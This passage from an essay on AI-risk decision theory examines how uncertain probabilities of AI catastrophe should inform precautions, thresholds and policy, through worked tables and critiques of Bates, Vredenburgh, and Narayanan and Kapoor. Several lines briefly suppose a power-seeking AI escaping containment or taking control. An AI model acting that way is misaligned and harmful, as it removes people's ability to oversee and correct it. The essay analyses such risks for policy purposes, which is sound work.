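When k is the same in every case, the covariance is zero and only the mean risk matters. Otherwise, the analyst has to know in which cases the precaution works. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, the FTX Foundation commenter who proposed the three splits, argued that a split helps with this only if it separates what we can't control from what we can. This means dividing the possibilities by facts that the precaution won't change, working out its effect in each case, and then averaging.

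Each split works like two draws. The first determines which risk applies, and the second determines whether the catastrophe happens. The table compares two precautions. One halves the odds of catastrophe at the second draw, whichever risk applies. The other halves the odds of getting the higher risk at the first draw.

| Possible risks | Fall in overall risk from acting on the second draw | Fall in overall risk from acting on the first draw |
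|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 4.7 points | 0.03 points |
| 1% or 19% | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 0.1 points | 4.7 points |

The last row is therefore a reason to give up on safety work only if the first draw represents a fact of nature rather than something people decide.

Zanotti and colleagues describe how disaster planners split earthquake risk into the hazard (the earthquake), the exposure (the people and buildings in its path) and the vulnerability (how easily it harms them). The split is useful because nobody can prevent the earthquake, so planners can take its probability as given and compare building codes or evacuation plans. With AI, the hazard comes from human decisions, and it is much harder to find a step that is clearly outside anyone's control.

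This is a problem for Bates's advice to prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds. He compared acting on the average risk to buying trousers for the average number of legs, 1.97. In a high-risk world, he suggested, we might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to stop it from disempowering us. In a low-risk world, we could treat it as we treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on voluntary good behaviour and committing huge resources if an outbreak occurs.

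The trousers example works because the buyer can find out the number of legs before buying, and because buying trousers doesn't change that number. Neither condition clearly holds for AI risk. Until we know which world we are in, we have to choose one policy that does reasonably well in both, and it may not resemble either of the two strategies. The pandemic strategy also assumes that people can still respond after the first outbreak, but they may not be able to respond to an AI system that is taking control.

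Bates's leading example shows that whether a world counts as safe can depend on policy. He wrote that if people can contain a power-seeking AI with a probability of about 60% or more, we very likely live in a safe world. But the chance of containment presumably depends on how much they spend on monitoring. In an invented case, monitoring costs 5 and cuts the risk of a loss of 100 from 12% to 1%. A government that stopped monitoring because the risk was only 1% would raise its expected cost from 6 to 12.

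Separate strategies do make sense when the best action depends on a fact that people can't change but can discover in time. Bates suggested asking whether alignment will turn out to be easy, which might qualify if someone defined "easy" precisely enough to test. The survey percentages don't identify such a fact, so they can't justify separate strategies.

### Aversion to ambiguity and to making no difference

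Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the winning colour. Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person would rather face a known 10% risk than one that might be 1% or 19%.

One way to model ambiguity aversion is to calculate the expected loss in each case, square it, average the squares and take the square root, which gives the worst cases extra weight. A more extreme rule is to use only the worst case. The table shows what a complete safeguard against a loss of 100 is worth under each rule.

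| Possible risks | Mean | Squared losses | Worst case only | Wants to make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 1% or 19% | 10 | 13.5 | 19 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 10 | 31.3 | 99.1 | 1.6 |

The last column is for a donor who dislikes the idea of having achieved almost nothing. This donor takes the square root of the expected loss removed in each case, averages the square roots and squares the result, so a large benefit in an unlikely case counts for less. In the bottom row, there is a 90% chance that the safeguard removed a risk of only 0.1%, so the donor values it at less than a sixth of its average benefit. The people who are averse to ambiguity are also uncomfortable with uncertainty, but they worry about the state of the world rather than their own contribution to it, and they value the safeguard at three to ten times its average benefit.

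The donor's attitude looks worse when many donors share it. Say one grant would save 10 lives for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000. If a thousand donors each choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all choose the gamble, and the gambles are independent, they save 20,000 on average. Because each donor wants to have personally made a difference, together they save about 10,000 fewer people on average, or 10 fewer per donor.

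Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend when the credences have little basis. Its weakness is that the amount someone would pay depends on how they split the risk. A person who has never analysed a 10% risk would pay 10 for the safeguard. If they then decide that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, they would pay 13.5, although the overall probability of catastrophe is still 10% and they have no new reason to think the safeguard works better.

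### Thresholds with a confidence level

Some regulators limit both the mean of a risk and the probability that it exceeds a stated level. Rules of this general kind include the US nuclear waste rule that requires 95% confidence in both the mean and the median dose, and the proposed limit on the 95th percentile for stored explosives.

For a single event, a confidence level used alone can produce perverse results. Suppose a rule approves a project if there is at least a 90% chance that its risk is below 3%. A project whose risk is either 9.9% or 10.1% fails, and so does one whose risk is either 1% or 19%. A project whose risk is either 0.1% or 99.1% passes, because there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1%. Yet all three projects are equally likely to end in catastrophe. A developer could satisfy the rule by concentrating nearly all the danger in the 10% of cases that the rule doesn't cover.

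Confidence levels are more useful as an addition to a limit on the mean. They can force a developer to gather evidence instead of relying on a favourable best guess. They also matter if many projects share one unknown risk. If 100 independent projects each have a 10% risk, a regulator who approves them all should expect about ten disasters. If the projects instead share a risk that is probably 0.1% but has a one in ten chance of being 99.1%, the expected number is still ten, but there could be about 99, and a society that could recover from ten disasters might not recover from that many.

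A risk threshold must also specify whether it applies to each decision or to all of them together. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh considers a rule against policies that carry a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she points out that each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced system may add too little risk to trigger the rule, even if all the decisions together would clearly trigger it. Suppose the limit is 1% and each of 100 deployments carries an independent risk of 0.5%. Each deployment is within the limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. If the deployments instead share an unknown risk level, equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% per deployment, the chance is still 35%.

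The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each deployment separately or all of them together. To keep the total risk below 1%, a regulator would have to limit each of the 100 deployments to about 0.01%, and would need to know in advance roughly how many there will be. Vredenburgh also warns that deployments can gradually weaken connected systems, as falling cash reserves weakened banks before the financial crisis. The hundredth deployment could then be much riskier than the first, and even a correct limit for each one would fail to keep the total below 1%.

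The EU's AI Act mostly avoids these choices. Zanotti and colleagues report that it defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which doesn't specify whether an uncertain probability should enter as a mean, a median or an upper percentile. This seldom matters in practice because the Act classifies many systems as high-risk by their use, such as law enforcement or the management of road traffic and electricity supply. Classifying by use is cruder than calculating a risk, but it doesn't require agreement on a number.

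### The case against using AI risk probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject these probabilities altogether. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted theory, or personal judgement backed by a track record, and they think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

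Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because drivers resemble one another. Asteroid researchers have never seen an impact that ended civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them extrapolate to the frequency and effects of large ones. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar cases nor a comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that they are guessing, and cite the wide spread of answers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the skilled forecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another, which suggests that more discussion may not supply valuable information.

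Their most original argument is about track records. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, yet showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores alike, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the log score, according to a new calculation. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a test made up of rare events could be much shorter. Someone who keeps giving 1% to events that practically never happen can be detected after about 300 questions, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 5%. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million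 takes about 30,000. More seriously, skill at predicting rare events in finance or geology may not carry over to AI, which a larger test wouldn't fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. Their claim that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range is weaker. As they acknowledge in a note, a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for stating the mean. They suggest that the median may better represent someone's true belief, but for a single event the mean is the forecaster's probability, so stating it is not an exaggeration.

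Their objection is partly political. They accept that private decision-makers, such as companies, may find the forecasts helpful. But they think a liberal state must be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, such as developers who want to release their models openly, and "a forecaster said 10%" isn't a justification. They think it is especially dangerous to multiply a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, and the calculation can no longer be used to tell good policies from bad ones.

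Grossi reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the models. He separates risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. He argues that no probability assigned to a layer of unknown survival stories is defensible, and that these stories may interact in unknown ways with the four that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne listed. In his view, people can at most offer a probability of doom that is conditional on some assumption about the unknown stories.

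If someone's probability that all four known layers fail is 6.25%, an extra layer can only lower the chance of disaster, however it interacts with the others, so the result lies between 0% and 6.25%. That upper limit is no more reliable than the four estimates behind it, and unknown routes to disaster could push the risk above it. A conditional probability can also be enough to compare two policies, provided that unknown scenarios affect both equally.

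A decision often doesn't need a precise probability. A safeguard that eliminates the risk is worth buying if the risk exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the loss. In the earlier example, the break-even risk is 5%, which is within the range of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament and well above most of the skilled forecasters' estimates. People who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about whether to buy that safeguard. If it cost 0.1 instead of 5, the break-even risk would be 0.1%, below both groups' median estimates, and most participants could support it without agreeing on the probability.

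Declining a safeguard also relies on a probability, even if nobody states it. A government that refuses to pay 0.1 to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that spending money and restricting people's freedom need different levels of justification, and that the burden falls on whoever wants the restriction. That principle is reasonable for bans, but it has less force against safety research or emergency planning, which restrict hardly anyone.

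They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. A sensible policy should also do well if the risk is high, but the condition they state covers only the case where it is negligible.

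Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a probability of doom alone. The chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation is lower if we count the likelihood that people would deflect it, but that lower figure is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. For asteroids, we can calculate the risk with no human response and compare. For AI there is no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Bates's low-risk worlds have the same problem, since somebody may use a low estimate to argue for cancelling precautions that the estimate already assumes.

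Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, where forecasters can build up a record. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. A government could combine the two ideas by committing in advance to stronger measures if certain events occur. Such a policy uses information as it arrives and doesn't require agreement today on the probability of catastrophe. It works only if the warning comes early enough to act on, which the forecasts again do not establish.
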